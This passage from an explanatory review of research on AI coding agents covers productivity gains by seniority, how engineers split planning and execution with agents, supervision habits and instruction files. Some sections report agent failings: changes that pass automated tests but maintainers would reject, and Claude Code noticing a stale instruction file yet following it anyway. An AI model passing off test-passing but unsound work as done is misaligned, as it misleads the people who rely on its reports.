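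The comparison by experience uses the same weekly method and gives the gain at three days of use a week. Mid-level engineers, the reference group, merged 21.3% more. This is higher than 15.0% because the subgroup model assumes that every extra day adds the same amount, whereas the true curve is flatter at first. More junior engineers and senior managers gained more than the reference group. Engineers who had been at Microsoft for 5 to 15 years gained 21.5%, and both newer and longer-serving colleagues gained more.

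The larger gains at both ends of the C-shaped pattern are uncertain. Engineers with less than a year at Microsoft gained the most, but they would be merging more pull requests each month anyway as they learn the job. Murphy-Hill and colleagues excluded anyone who had been there for under six months, although they warn that the rest may still have been settling in. At the senior end, the larger gains by grade were among managers, who usually merge few pull requests to begin with. For example, a manager who goes from two a month to three has gained 50%, while an engineer who goes from twelve to fifteen has gained 25% but added three times as many.

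The researchers also surveyed people who had attended an internal training day on agents and received 609 responses. One respondent called the tools "an especially good fit for experienced, senior developers", who can divide work into pieces that an agent can handle and then judge the result, and doubted that juniors could use them as effectively. A principal engineer, one of the higher grades, described tasks that needed 5 to 10 clarifying prompts and then several more about errors, with each round taking 10 to 15 minutes. This engineer didn't mind the delays, which left time for reviewing code, reading design documents or attending meetings. Because respondents had chosen to attend the training day and one researcher selected the quotations, the quotations show how some enthusiasts explain their gains, but not how common such gains are.

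Adoption of the agents gives a weak hint in the same direction. The odds that an engineer would try Copilot CLI in a given week were about 22% higher one grade above mid-level than at mid-level, and 13–14% lower in the two grades below. Years at Microsoft made almost no difference. Colleagues' use mattered far more, with the odds more than tripling when over a quarter of the engineers in the same part of the organisation were already using it. Once engineers had tried Copilot CLI, seniors were no more likely than mid-level engineers to keep using it.

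Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, encourages its staff to use them and owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They disclose this and say it may have influenced their questions and interpretation. One result favours Microsoft's own product, as weeks with Copilot CLI were associated with 24.9% more merged pull requests, compared with 11.4% for Claude Code. They suggest that engineers may use the two tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI may fit Microsoft's way of working better. These figures all come from Microsoft alone, and gains were similar across grades at the company with the doubling target.

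### Why the studies disagree

A common explanation is that the effect depends on the kind of tool. Autocomplete supplies syntax and library calls, which seniors mostly know already. An agent carries out a whole change, leaving the engineer to divide up the work beforehand and check it afterward. Suppose a junior and a senior engineer both need to write the online shop's automatic retry. Autocomplete saves the junior a search for the right library call and the senior a few keystrokes. An agent gives both a finished loop in a minute, but the senior is more likely to notice that it creates a new payment key on every attempt and could charge a customer twice. On this account, juniors should gain more from autocomplete and seniors more from agents. The economists Ide and Talamàs similarly predicted that, for work in general, AI that only assists people would help the least knowledgeable most,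 while AI that works by itself would help the most knowledgeable.

The results only partly fit this explanation. Daniotti and colleagues found gains only among experienced developers, in data that end in 2024, before agents were in wide use. They suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes, but they did not test this. If they are right, checking already mattered with the earlier tools. At Microsoft in 2026, junior engineers using agents gained more than mid-level ones, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that their comparison can't separate the tools' effect on each group from the kinds of task each group works on. A direct test would give juniors and seniors the same tasks with both kinds of tool, but none of these studies did that. Session logs, which show how engineers of different skill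 instruct an agent, come closer to such a test.

In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) model an agent that lets developers work in programming languages they don't know, but only as far as they can specify what they want and verify the result. They followed 5,346 GitHub developers who started using Claude Code between April 2025 and January 2026. In the first month with Claude Code, the average developer worked in 2.5 more languages than would otherwise be expected, compared with 0.9 before. About two thirds of this increase remained when Quispe and Xu excluded every commit Claude had co-written.

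Among developers who had been equally active before, those who had worked in few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as those who had already worked in many. So narrow specialists, who could be junior or senior, gained the most new languages. A developer who has written only Python for fifteen years may be able to describe and test a Rust program without being able to write one. But Quispe and Xu measured how many languages people used, not how much they got done. They also warn that someone may install Claude Code because they have already decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language. Both have worked for GitHub or its parent company.

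A second explanation is that "experience" means something different in each study.

| Study | Tools and period | Measure of experience | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022 | Years of programming | Less experienced, on borderline evidence |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–2023 | Years at Microsoft, job grade, earlier output | Less experienced, but possibly by chance |
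| Paradis and colleagues | Autocomplete and editing features, 2024 | Seniority at Google | No difference highlighted |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Any AI, up to 2024 | Years on GitHub | More experienced |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, 2026 | Job grade, years at Microsoft | Both ends |

The two Microsoft studies in the table partly test this explanation, because each measured experience in more than one way. In both, years of service and job grade gave similar results, so the choice between them doesn't explain the disagreement. Years on GitHub could differ more, because an engineer with 20 years of experience and a new account would count as a beginner. None of the studies in the table measured how well people knew the code they were changing, although familiarity with the task did affect the slowdown in METR's first trial.

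The way researchers group developers can also affect the result. Cui and colleagues split developers at the median length of service, which was between two and four years, so their "long tenure" group includes people with five years at Microsoft and people with 25. Suppose the true gains were 40% for newcomers, 20% for the middle and 35% for veterans, and that veterans made up a fifth of the long-tenure group. That group's average would be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 35% = 23%, and the study would report that gains fall with experience. A C-shaped pattern may therefore have existed undetected in 2023. Cui and colleagues also tried four groups and found broadly the same result, though the estimates were even less precise.

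The third explanation is that pull requests make up a smaller share of a senior engineer's work. Suppose a junior spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on pull requests and a senior spends 8, with the rest going on design, review and meetings. Each pull request takes 4 hours, and AI cuts that to 3. If both keep spending the same hours on pull requests, both complete a third more of them, and a study would report equal gains. But the work that used to fill the week now takes the junior 35 hours and the senior 38, so the junior is 1.14 times as fast overall and the senior only 1.05 times. Percentage gains in pull requests can therefore make AI look as useful to people who write little code as to people who write a lot.

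Pull request counts can also understate senior engineers' gains. A principal engineer who reviews designs while an agent works may be getting more design work done, which those counts would not include. Pull requests also record the outcome, but not the effort, of what Vella and Blincoe call "supervisory engineering work": directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. Murphy-Hill and colleagues restricted their outcome analyses to engineers who had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout, so those analyses exclude seniors who had almost stopped writing code.

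Heilman and colleagues tested a small part of this explanation. If Copilot only moved engineers from reviewing to writing, they should have reviewed less in the weeks when they used it most. Instead, both reviews and pull requests increased. But the researchers counted reviews without judging how careful they were, did not measure design, and did not separate seniors from juniors. Between them, the two Microsoft teams had job grades and review counts, so the company could check whether seniors who use agents also review more.

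## What do engineers still decide when AI writes the code?

When engineers work with a coding agent, they still make most of the decisions about what to build, while the agent makes most of those about how to build it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest record of this division of labour, analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session and 20% of the execution decisions. This is roughly what one would expect if AI mainly removes typing, although the agent also did some of the design, since it made the other 30% of the planning decisions.

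### How Anthropic sorted the decisions

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions in it. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write, which language to use and which commands to run. The model then credited each decision to the person or to Claude.

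Suppose an engineer asks the agent to add the online shop's automatic retry, send the same Stripe key with every attempt, and test what happens when the first reply gets lost. The agent decides on its own to log failed attempts too, so the engineer has made three of the four planning decisions, or 75%. The agent then chooses the file, the structure of the loop, the names and the test command, while the engineer insists on one existing library function. The engineer has therefore made one of the five execution decisions, or 20%.

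A count like this weights every decision equally, though the choice to use a key matters far more than the choice of a file. It also includes only decisions that somebody made. Nobody in this session considered what happens if staff restart the payment queue after a weekend, so that missing decision doesn't appear in the count.

Anthropic's two categories don't quite match design and typing either. The choice of programming language counts as execution, although a team may have to keep that language for years, so the agent's share of design could be higher than 30%. But engineers also make many decisions in meetings or in their heads before they open a session, and those appear in the transcript only if the engineers include them in an instruction.

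A typical session had about four exchanges. Each prompt led the agent to take around ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

People handed AI a good deal of work besides coding. In 56% of the sessions, the main work was writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents. Another 17% were about operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, 14% were about understanding a system or planning a change, and 13% produced data analysis or prose. Between October and April, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%.

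### Domain knowledge and coding skill

The model also rated how expert each person seemed at the task, on five levels from novice to expert, based on how precisely they framed instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating is specific to the task, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice that the script mishandles an unusual month-end case.

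In a typical novice session, Claude took about five actions and wrote 600 words per prompt. In a typical expert session, it took 12 actions and wrote 3,200 words, which is 140% more actions and about 430% more output. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in the work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the person's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

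Anthropic measured success in two main ways. The first was the model's rating, based on the transcript, of whether the person achieved their goal fully, partly or not at all. The second, verified success, also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the person's explicit confirmation. The comparison by expertise adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the person worked in software.

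| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, when the session ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Intermediates had a verified success rate at least 13 percentage points higher than novices, while experts were no more than about five points ahead of intermediates. When a session ran into errors or failed tests, 19% of novices abandoned it without getting any code from it, compared with 5–7% of everyone else.

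Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupations came within seven percentage points of software workers on verified success, and managers did slightly better. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to say when they have got what they wanted.

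These results suggest that knowing the problem matters more than knowing how to code. If programming skill determined success, the accountant should do much worse than an engineer, even on an accounting script. But each person set their own goal, and the goals may have differed in difficulty in ways Anthropic couldn't measure. An accountant's one-off script, for example, doesn't have to work within a million-line codebase. People outside software who use a coding agent are also probably more comfortable with programming than their colleagues. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the accountant could safely change the shop's payment service.

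The small gap between intermediates and experts may be more relevant to experienced engineers. A working grasp of the subject seems to be enough for most sessions, so deep expertise would raise an agent's success rate only a little. Expertise could still matter a great deal in the rare session where a mistake has serious consequences, but an average success rate would hardly reflect this.

### How far to trust the session data

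The results depend on labels that a model assigned to long, often complicated transcripts. Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. The labels also matched those of a stronger reference model on a majority of sessions, but that could still leave many errors. Anthropic considers the sessions too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

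The model also rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings overlap. One sign of expertise is what a person asks Claude to verify, and one sign of verified success is passing tests. Someone who always asks for tests would therefore score higher on both, even if their code were no better. This can't explain all of the difference in success, since novices also did worse on partial success, which required no hard evidence. But the model might also have rated a session as more successful because the person wrote precise instructions.

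Anthropic also did not see what happened after a session ended. If the agent's retry code passed its tests and went into a commit, the session would count as a verified success, even if the code later charged a customer twice.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits from the finding that people in almost any job can use it successfully. But the company published the instructions it gave the model, and it took many of its example sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions by open-source developers. Outsiders could therefore try the same method on that collection.

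The 70% and 20% apply only to sessions where a person and the agent take turns. Anthropic excluded agents that run from a single prompt or as part of an automated system, which account for a substantial share of its activity. People probably make a smaller share of the decisions in those cases, because they have fewer chances to step in.

### Records from Cursor and Codex

Cursor, the code editor that most developers chose in METR's first trial, added an agent in November 2024. Suproteem Sarkar, a researcher at the University of Chicago, used Cursor's data to study 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Nearly two thirds of first messages to the agent asked it to write code, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's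 coding agent* (2025), and others asked it to explain errors, interpret existing code or draw up a plan.

More experienced developers were slightly more likely to plan before asking for code. An extra 6.6 years of experience was associated with a 1.6-percentage-point higher chance of sending planning messages first and a 0.8-point lower chance of asking for explanations. At that rate, 20 more years would add only about five points to the chance of planning first. Sarkar suggests that agents may be shifting software work from the "syntactic" activity of typing to the "semantic" activity of instructing and evaluating.

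The study also compares autocomplete with an agent on one platform, which the trials and company studies of seniority did not do. Less experienced people were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions. With the agent, the same extra 6.6 years of experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate, after allowing for role, sector and seniority. People who planned first also had a higher acceptance rate with the agent. This supports the idea that agents are more useful to people who can say clearly what they want.

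But accepting code is weak evidence that the code is good. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and it seems unlikely that they were better at specifying or judging it. They may have asked for simpler changes, or checked less carefully. Some of the difference between experienced and inexperienced engineers could have similar causes.

Sarkar also estimated that, after the agent became Cursor's default mode, organisations with access merged 39% more code changes a week than they otherwise would have. The share of changes they later undid did not change significantly over six months. This difference-in-differences estimate is based on 24 organisations with access and only eight without, so unusual events at a few companies could have affected it.

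*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own agent, Codex, shows more clearly how much work people hand over at once. The study used a model to estimate how long each request would have taken an experienced person without AI. The monthly share of users with individual accounts who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more of work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Part of the increase may reflect heavier use, because someone who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one long one.

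Larger requests leave more of the decisions to the agent, unless the person writes longer instructions. People seemed to make their largest request first and then refine the result. They were more than twice as likely to ask for over an hour of work in the first message of a session as in the fourth.

In the Codex study, the largest share of the agent's output at most levels of seniority in client companies went to engineering operations, such as configuring systems and managing repositories. Writing code took an especially large share among early-career workers and contractors, while executives and managers used more of the output for documents. The study therefore doesn't support a simple split in which junior engineers use agents to write code and senior people use them for management. These shares are measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and a task that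 generates a lot of text doesn't necessarily save a lot of time. All the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

### How engineers keep control

Usage data show what people ask for, but not why they keep some decisions for themselves. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers use agents on tasks they chose themselves and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to vibe coding, which means trusting an agent's code without reviewing it carefully.

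Eleven of the 13 developers were building new features, and all 11 controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan that the agent had drafted, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Two of the plans had more than 70 steps, but neither developer let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Across the whole group, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. A single step can involve many actions, so this is compatible with Anthropic's finding of ten actions per prompt.

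The developers reviewed the agent's code more closely when they knew the subject well. Nine working within their expertise reviewed every change. Three working outside theirs did not always read the code, but watched what the agent did and tested the program's behavior. Another developer used the agent to explain an unfamiliar codebase and wrote the code by hand. If experts generally check the most, agents may save them the least time on the work they know best. Consistent with this, METR's first trial found larger slowdowns on familiar tasks.

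Engineers can check an agent's work carefully and still save a lot of time. One developer in the study used an agent to move a project to React, a library for building web interfaces, in three days, and thought the work would have taken two weeks by hand. Huang and colleagues suspect that the agent did well because React is so common and the existing code gave it a structure to follow.

Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, interviewed ten senior engineers and ten juniors with a year of experience or less. Companies made some decisions for them by restricting which AI tools they could use and which data they could share, and some companies required regular use of a particular tool. Sixteen of the 20 engineers said their employers encouraged AI use.

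In code they knew well, seniors typically arrived with a design, handed the AI small pieces of work and insisted on changes small enough to review. One expected some designs to fail during implementation and was happy to revise them. In unfamiliar code, seniors used AI to investigate before they let it write much. They asked for diagrams, the pros and cons of a design, or the path a request takes through the code. It is hard for an agent to get that path wrong without the engineer noticing.

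The juniors spent 30 minutes with Cursor on a small web application that froze without showing an error. They did not know the code, and their approaches varied much more. One stopped the agent when its edits got out of control, because the fix needed only three lines. Another said using agents in unfamiliar code was like "free-falling", and a third trusted Cursor more than their own judgment until they had learned the code. Afterward, six of the ten felt less confident about coding without AI.

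Feng and colleagues watched the juniors work but mostly relied on the seniors' descriptions of their own habits. This is an important weakness in the comparison, because people often describe themselves as more careful than they are. Still, the seniors' answers suggest that general experience helps an engineer know what to ask in an unfamiliar codebase.

### How the working day has changed

Engineers who delegate to agents spend their time on different activities. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own tasks for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised the agent. From the drawings and recordings, the researchers identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable instructions.

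They adapted these from an older description of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. Those machines mostly carry out a person's instructions, whereas a coding agent has more freedom to choose how to do the job. The participants saw the older description before they drew their own, which may have made the results more alike. Park and colleagues then looked at developers' discussions on Reddit and found three ways of keeping supervision manageable: putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the checking, and writing down instructions to avoid repeating corrections.

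Lyu and colleagues interviewed people who build coding agents, who said that teams now test and version their specifications and prompts, as they do with code. Teams also increasingly decide how to evaluate a result before building it. For the shop's retry, the team would first write down that a lost reply must never lead to a second charge, then turn this into a test that any version of the code has to pass. In the follow-up survey, 71% to 95% of respondents agreed with each of the five changes the researchers had identified.

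Much of the work left to engineers is familiar. Lyu and colleagues regard reviewing generated code and evaluating the agent as new work, but they see requirements, coordination and deployment as old work that had been easy to overlook. Many of Huang and colleagues' participants controlled agents with old habits such as version control, small steps and tests. Five of the 13 tested more systematically with an agent than without one. One survey respondent described prompting as "applying the lessons of software engineering to narrative".

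In *We don't write code anymore*, a practitioner's account on the blog of the software company Sanity, the engineer still expects to understand what changed and why before a colleague sees a pull request. The agent first has to fix failed tests and obvious faults by itself, so that the engineer can concentrate on the boundaries of the change, its behaviour and how it might fail. Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026) similarly conclude in *More Than Productivity?* that agents move developers away from implementation and toward earlier decisions.

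Some practitioners expect engineers to run teams of agents. Osmani, in *The Factory Model*, compares the engineer's job to building a factory that produces the software. OpenAI's staff already work somewhat like this. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of those who used Codex had five or more agents running at once, and only 10.7% never had more than one. But 67.4% of users at client companies never ran two agents at once, as Johnston and colleagues report. OpenAI's employees have unlimited use of the tools and colleagues who know them well, so their habits may show where other companies are heading, but not how most engineers worked in mid-2026.

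Supervising agents seems to make work easier for about half of users and harder for a large minority. In the survey reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 51% of technical agent users said agents had lowered their mental load, and 31% said agents had raised it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". These answers had almost no relation to how many hours people thought they had saved (a correlation of 0.11), so a manager who looks only at time saved would miss the added mental load.

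Working with agents doesn't always help. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a two-day industrial study of robotics tasks, found that developers with an agent did not complete more tasks, finish faster or produce solutions that worked better than those without AI. The researchers attributed this largely to the difference between real projects and the tidy, benchmark-like tasks in their earlier work, and to the developers' inexperience with agents. By the second day, the gap in code quality and readability had narrowed, but the gap in how well the solutions worked mostly remained. The agent did at least as well as people without AI on both days on only one task, generating matrices that describe a robot's path. With so little practice, the developers may not have known which work to give the agent.

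### Whether agents can plan too

Experienced engineers disagree most about whether agents are suited to planning. Huang and colleagues counted how many of their 99 survey respondents mentioned each kind of work as suitable or unsuitable for agents.

| Kind of work | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or straightforward tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
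| Planning a feature | 6 | 3 |
| High-level plans, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic or tasks that need domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

The researchers contacted people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and 6% responded, so these opinions probably lean in favour of agents. Even so, most respondents who mentioned architecture would not leave it to an agent.

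Some of the disagreement is about how much help counts as planning. Several respondents brainstormed or talked through a problem with an agent but made the decision themselves. One developer the researchers observed told the agent to challenge the proposed design, and another had it draw the system's architecture to see where a new feature would fit. Such help can improve a design without saving any typing, and it would hardly appear in logs of generated code.

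*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who draft plans with an agent over several rounds. One wrote a specification, had an agent explain it, and had another agent turn the result into a prompt for the coding agent. Others found that a vague plan led the agent to misread the goal or overlook constraints. "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code", one said. The same developer found it hard to put everything that mattered into a prompt in about 15 seconds.

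Since late 2025, some practitioners have argued that agents need much less direction. Osmani compares an agent to a newly hired engineer who receives a specification, breaks it into smaller tasks and explores the code without further help. Cooper reports in *Coding Is Dead, Long Live Programming* that commentators now say coding is dead because agents have succeeded at many more coding tasks since the December 2025 models and are starting to handle short tasks without human review. The programmer still has a role in working with the agent to produce programs.

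The survey by Huang and colleagues ended in October 2025, before those models appeared, so its respondents might rate agents' planning more highly today. Anthropic's data cover the change, but the 70% is an average over all seven months, so it can't show whether Claude's share of planning grew. The number of planning decisions an agent makes also doesn't measure how good they are.

Osmani's agent starts from a specification, so somebody has already decided what the software should do. If the specification for the retry forbids charging a customer twice for one order, an agent can plan the key, the delays and the tests. But it can't decide on its own whether the shop should still charge a customer on Monday for a payment that failed on Friday. That depends on what the shop has promised its customers and how many complaints it will accept, so an engineer may have to ask the people who run the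 shop.

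## What knowledge of a system do AI agents lack, and can it be supplied?

An agent can read every file in a codebase, but some of what engineers know about a system may not be in any file. The classic argument for this is Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), which holds that the real product of programming is the theory in the programmers' heads, and that code and documents contain only part of it.

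### Why documents may not be enough

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of something if they can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of the online shop's payment system could explain what each part of the code corresponds to in the shop's business, why the team wrote it that way, and how best to add a new kind of payment.

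Naur's main evidence is a story about two teams. The first wrote a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. The second wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and had the annotated code, extensive design notes and advice from the first team. In several major cases, the second team proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, even though the notes discussed them at length. The first team saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first team's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

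The second team had the relevant facts in writing but didn't see that they applied. Similarly, an agent could read everything and still make a change that works but doesn't fit the system.

Naur went further, claiming that nobody could write this knowledge down completely, even in principle. Changing a program well depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur compared this to recognising a face or a tune, which people can do without being able to state the criteria. The lack of stated criteria doesn't stop a machine from learning to do this, since language models pick up many similarities from examples that nobody has stated as rules. Facts that no text contains, such as the weekend restarts of the shop's payment queue, are a bigger obstacle.

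### Four kinds of constraint knowledge

Constraint knowledge can be sorted by what it is about, which also affects where an agent could find it.

| Kind | Example | Where an agent could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Business rule | In US medical records, a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis | Published guidelines, or a company's private policy |
| Hidden dependency | Staff restart the payment queue after Stripe has forgotten the keys | Partly in Stripe's documents, partly nowhere |
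| Unwritten convention | A project stores money in whole cents, never as decimal numbers | Existing code, if it is consistent |
| Reason for a past choice | An odd-looking line must stay because older data depends on it | Old discussions or the history of changes, if anyone explained it there |

Published business rules are the easiest kind of knowledge to test. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted one error in each of several short functions and asked AI models to review them without a specification. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as an off-by-one mistake in splitting a list into pages, in every run. Errors that broke only the rules of a particular trade were harder to find. Four AI reviewers examined five such functions five times each, and all four missed the error involving a diagnosis rule every time. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for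 jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this in all five runs, while Claude marked the swapped figures as correct in all five.

Zietsman also wrote the rules as executable specifications (examples of required behaviour that run as tests), and these caught every error. Zietsman acknowledges that the comparison favours the specifications, because whoever wrote them already knew where the errors were. But that bias doesn't affect the finding that the reviewers missed errors, and a company's private rules should be even harder for a model that can't have been trained on them.

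### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures whether project maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes automated tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and an agent solves an issue if its change passes the tests. METR asked four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

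Maintainers' judgments vary, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

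The maintainers recorded three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, which included ignoring the project's standards. Only some of these failures come from missing knowledge. An agent may fail to fix a problem because it made a mistake, and METR doesn't separate code that breaks a project's conventions from code that would be poor in any project. Maintainers also rejected a third of the human changes, which suggests that standards differ between maintainers or shift over time.

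METR does not claim that agents cannot meet the standards. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise the change after review. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the agents look better. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports a newer figure from a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. The benchmark measures whether senior open-source maintainers would merge an AI's change. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset. That score is weak evidence about ordinary tasks, and stronger models have come out since.

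### Clean and messy versions of the same code

When knowledge is in the code but hard to read there, an agent may still find it with more work. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested this in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* with six pairs of codebases. The two versions in a pair behaved the same and shared an architecture, but one broke far more of the rules in SonarQube, a program that checks code for poor style and needless complexity. Agents had created three of the pairs by making clean code messy, for example by duplicating logic and adding dead code, and the other three by cleaning up messy code.

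Trivedi and Schmitt wrote 33 tasks and had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempt each one ten times on each of two versions of the code, one cleaner than the other, for 660 attempts in total. The agents passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner version and 92.1% on the messier one, but they worked differently on the two.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Text read by the model, clean vs. messy | Returns to files already edited, clean vs. messy |
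|---|---|---|---|
| Changes across several modules | 14 | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Changes in one dense method or class | 13 | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| All tasks, including six simple controls | 33 | −7.1% | −33.8% |

The reduction in text read varied by task. On one task, the clean version had replaced two very large functions with about ten named helpers each, so agents could search for the right name, and they read 35% less text. But on 11 of the 27 tasks that were not controls, agents read more text in the clean version, often because the cleanup had spread the logic over more places. Usage also varied between attempts at the same task on the same code. The attempt that used the most text typically used 2.5 times as much as the one that used the least.

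Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so their finding that clean code didn't raise the pass rate runs against their employer's interest. But pass rates were already above 90%, which left little room for improvement. More important here, both versions contained the same rules and dependencies, so the experiment tests whether agents cope with knowledge that is hard to read, not knowledge that is missing. The 7% saving in text also doesn't show that engineers saved time.

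### Controlled tests of instruction files

The most common way to supply missing knowledge is an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents read at the start of a session. Developers use it to record how to build and test the project, how it is organised, and which conventions it follows.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written instruction files for agents. With AI-generated files, the success rate was 0.5% lower on the popular projects and 2% lower on the others. With the developers' own files, it was 2.4% higher. Chance could explain each of these changes, but the difference between the developers' files and the generated ones was statistically significant. Generated files also increased the cost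 of running the agents by more than 20%, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the higher cost. But overviews of the codebase, which many guides recommend, didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner.

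Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three projects. After examining near-misses, in which an agent failed only a few tests, Khatri concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not facts about the project. For example, one task called for refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent instead retried after a failure. Naur might have counted that as missing theory, since the right pattern depends on how the rest of the program handles such cases. The study was also small, and Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

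Both studies measured success by whether tests passed, and such tests seldom check conventions. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) tested conventions directly with ten choices, such as whether to store money in whole cents or record times with a time zone. Agents chose the better form in all 1,125 decisions when they had a correct written standard, and 33% of the time when they had none. When the standard was out of date and called for the worse form, they never chose the better one, even though the existing code used the better one. So instruction files can supply conventions well, and benchmarks that only run tests would miss most of that benefit.

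Instruction files can also mislead agents when they fall behind the code. A team that moves from printing progress messages to a logging library may leave the old instruction in place. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code typically noticed this conflict, mentioned it in its final reply, and followed the outdated file anyway. When one sentence giving existing code precedence in any conflict was added to the user's own instruction file, two agents followed the code in nine out of ten choices across 40 projects. But if a team had just decided to adopt logging and most of its code still printed messages, that sentence would lead agents to keep printing.

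Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (*When Instruction Files Go Stale*, November 2026) took outdated instructions from three active projects and ran two models 732 times on 22 bug fixes, with the instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. One instruction named a test command for a folder that had since moved, and agents tried to use the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. Another described how to add a component, and agents acted on it in about two thirds of runs. The third gave a location that the tasks didn't require, and agents never used it.

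Agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run. With the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about two more actions per run than with the corrected one, or a third more, and in 19 of its 40 runs the first check of the fix ran no tests. No agent repaired the instruction file, so the same fault would affect every later session that needed the command. Mehtiyev and colleagues also cite a check by Treude and Baltes, who flagged possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 projects.

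### Descriptions of a system's architecture

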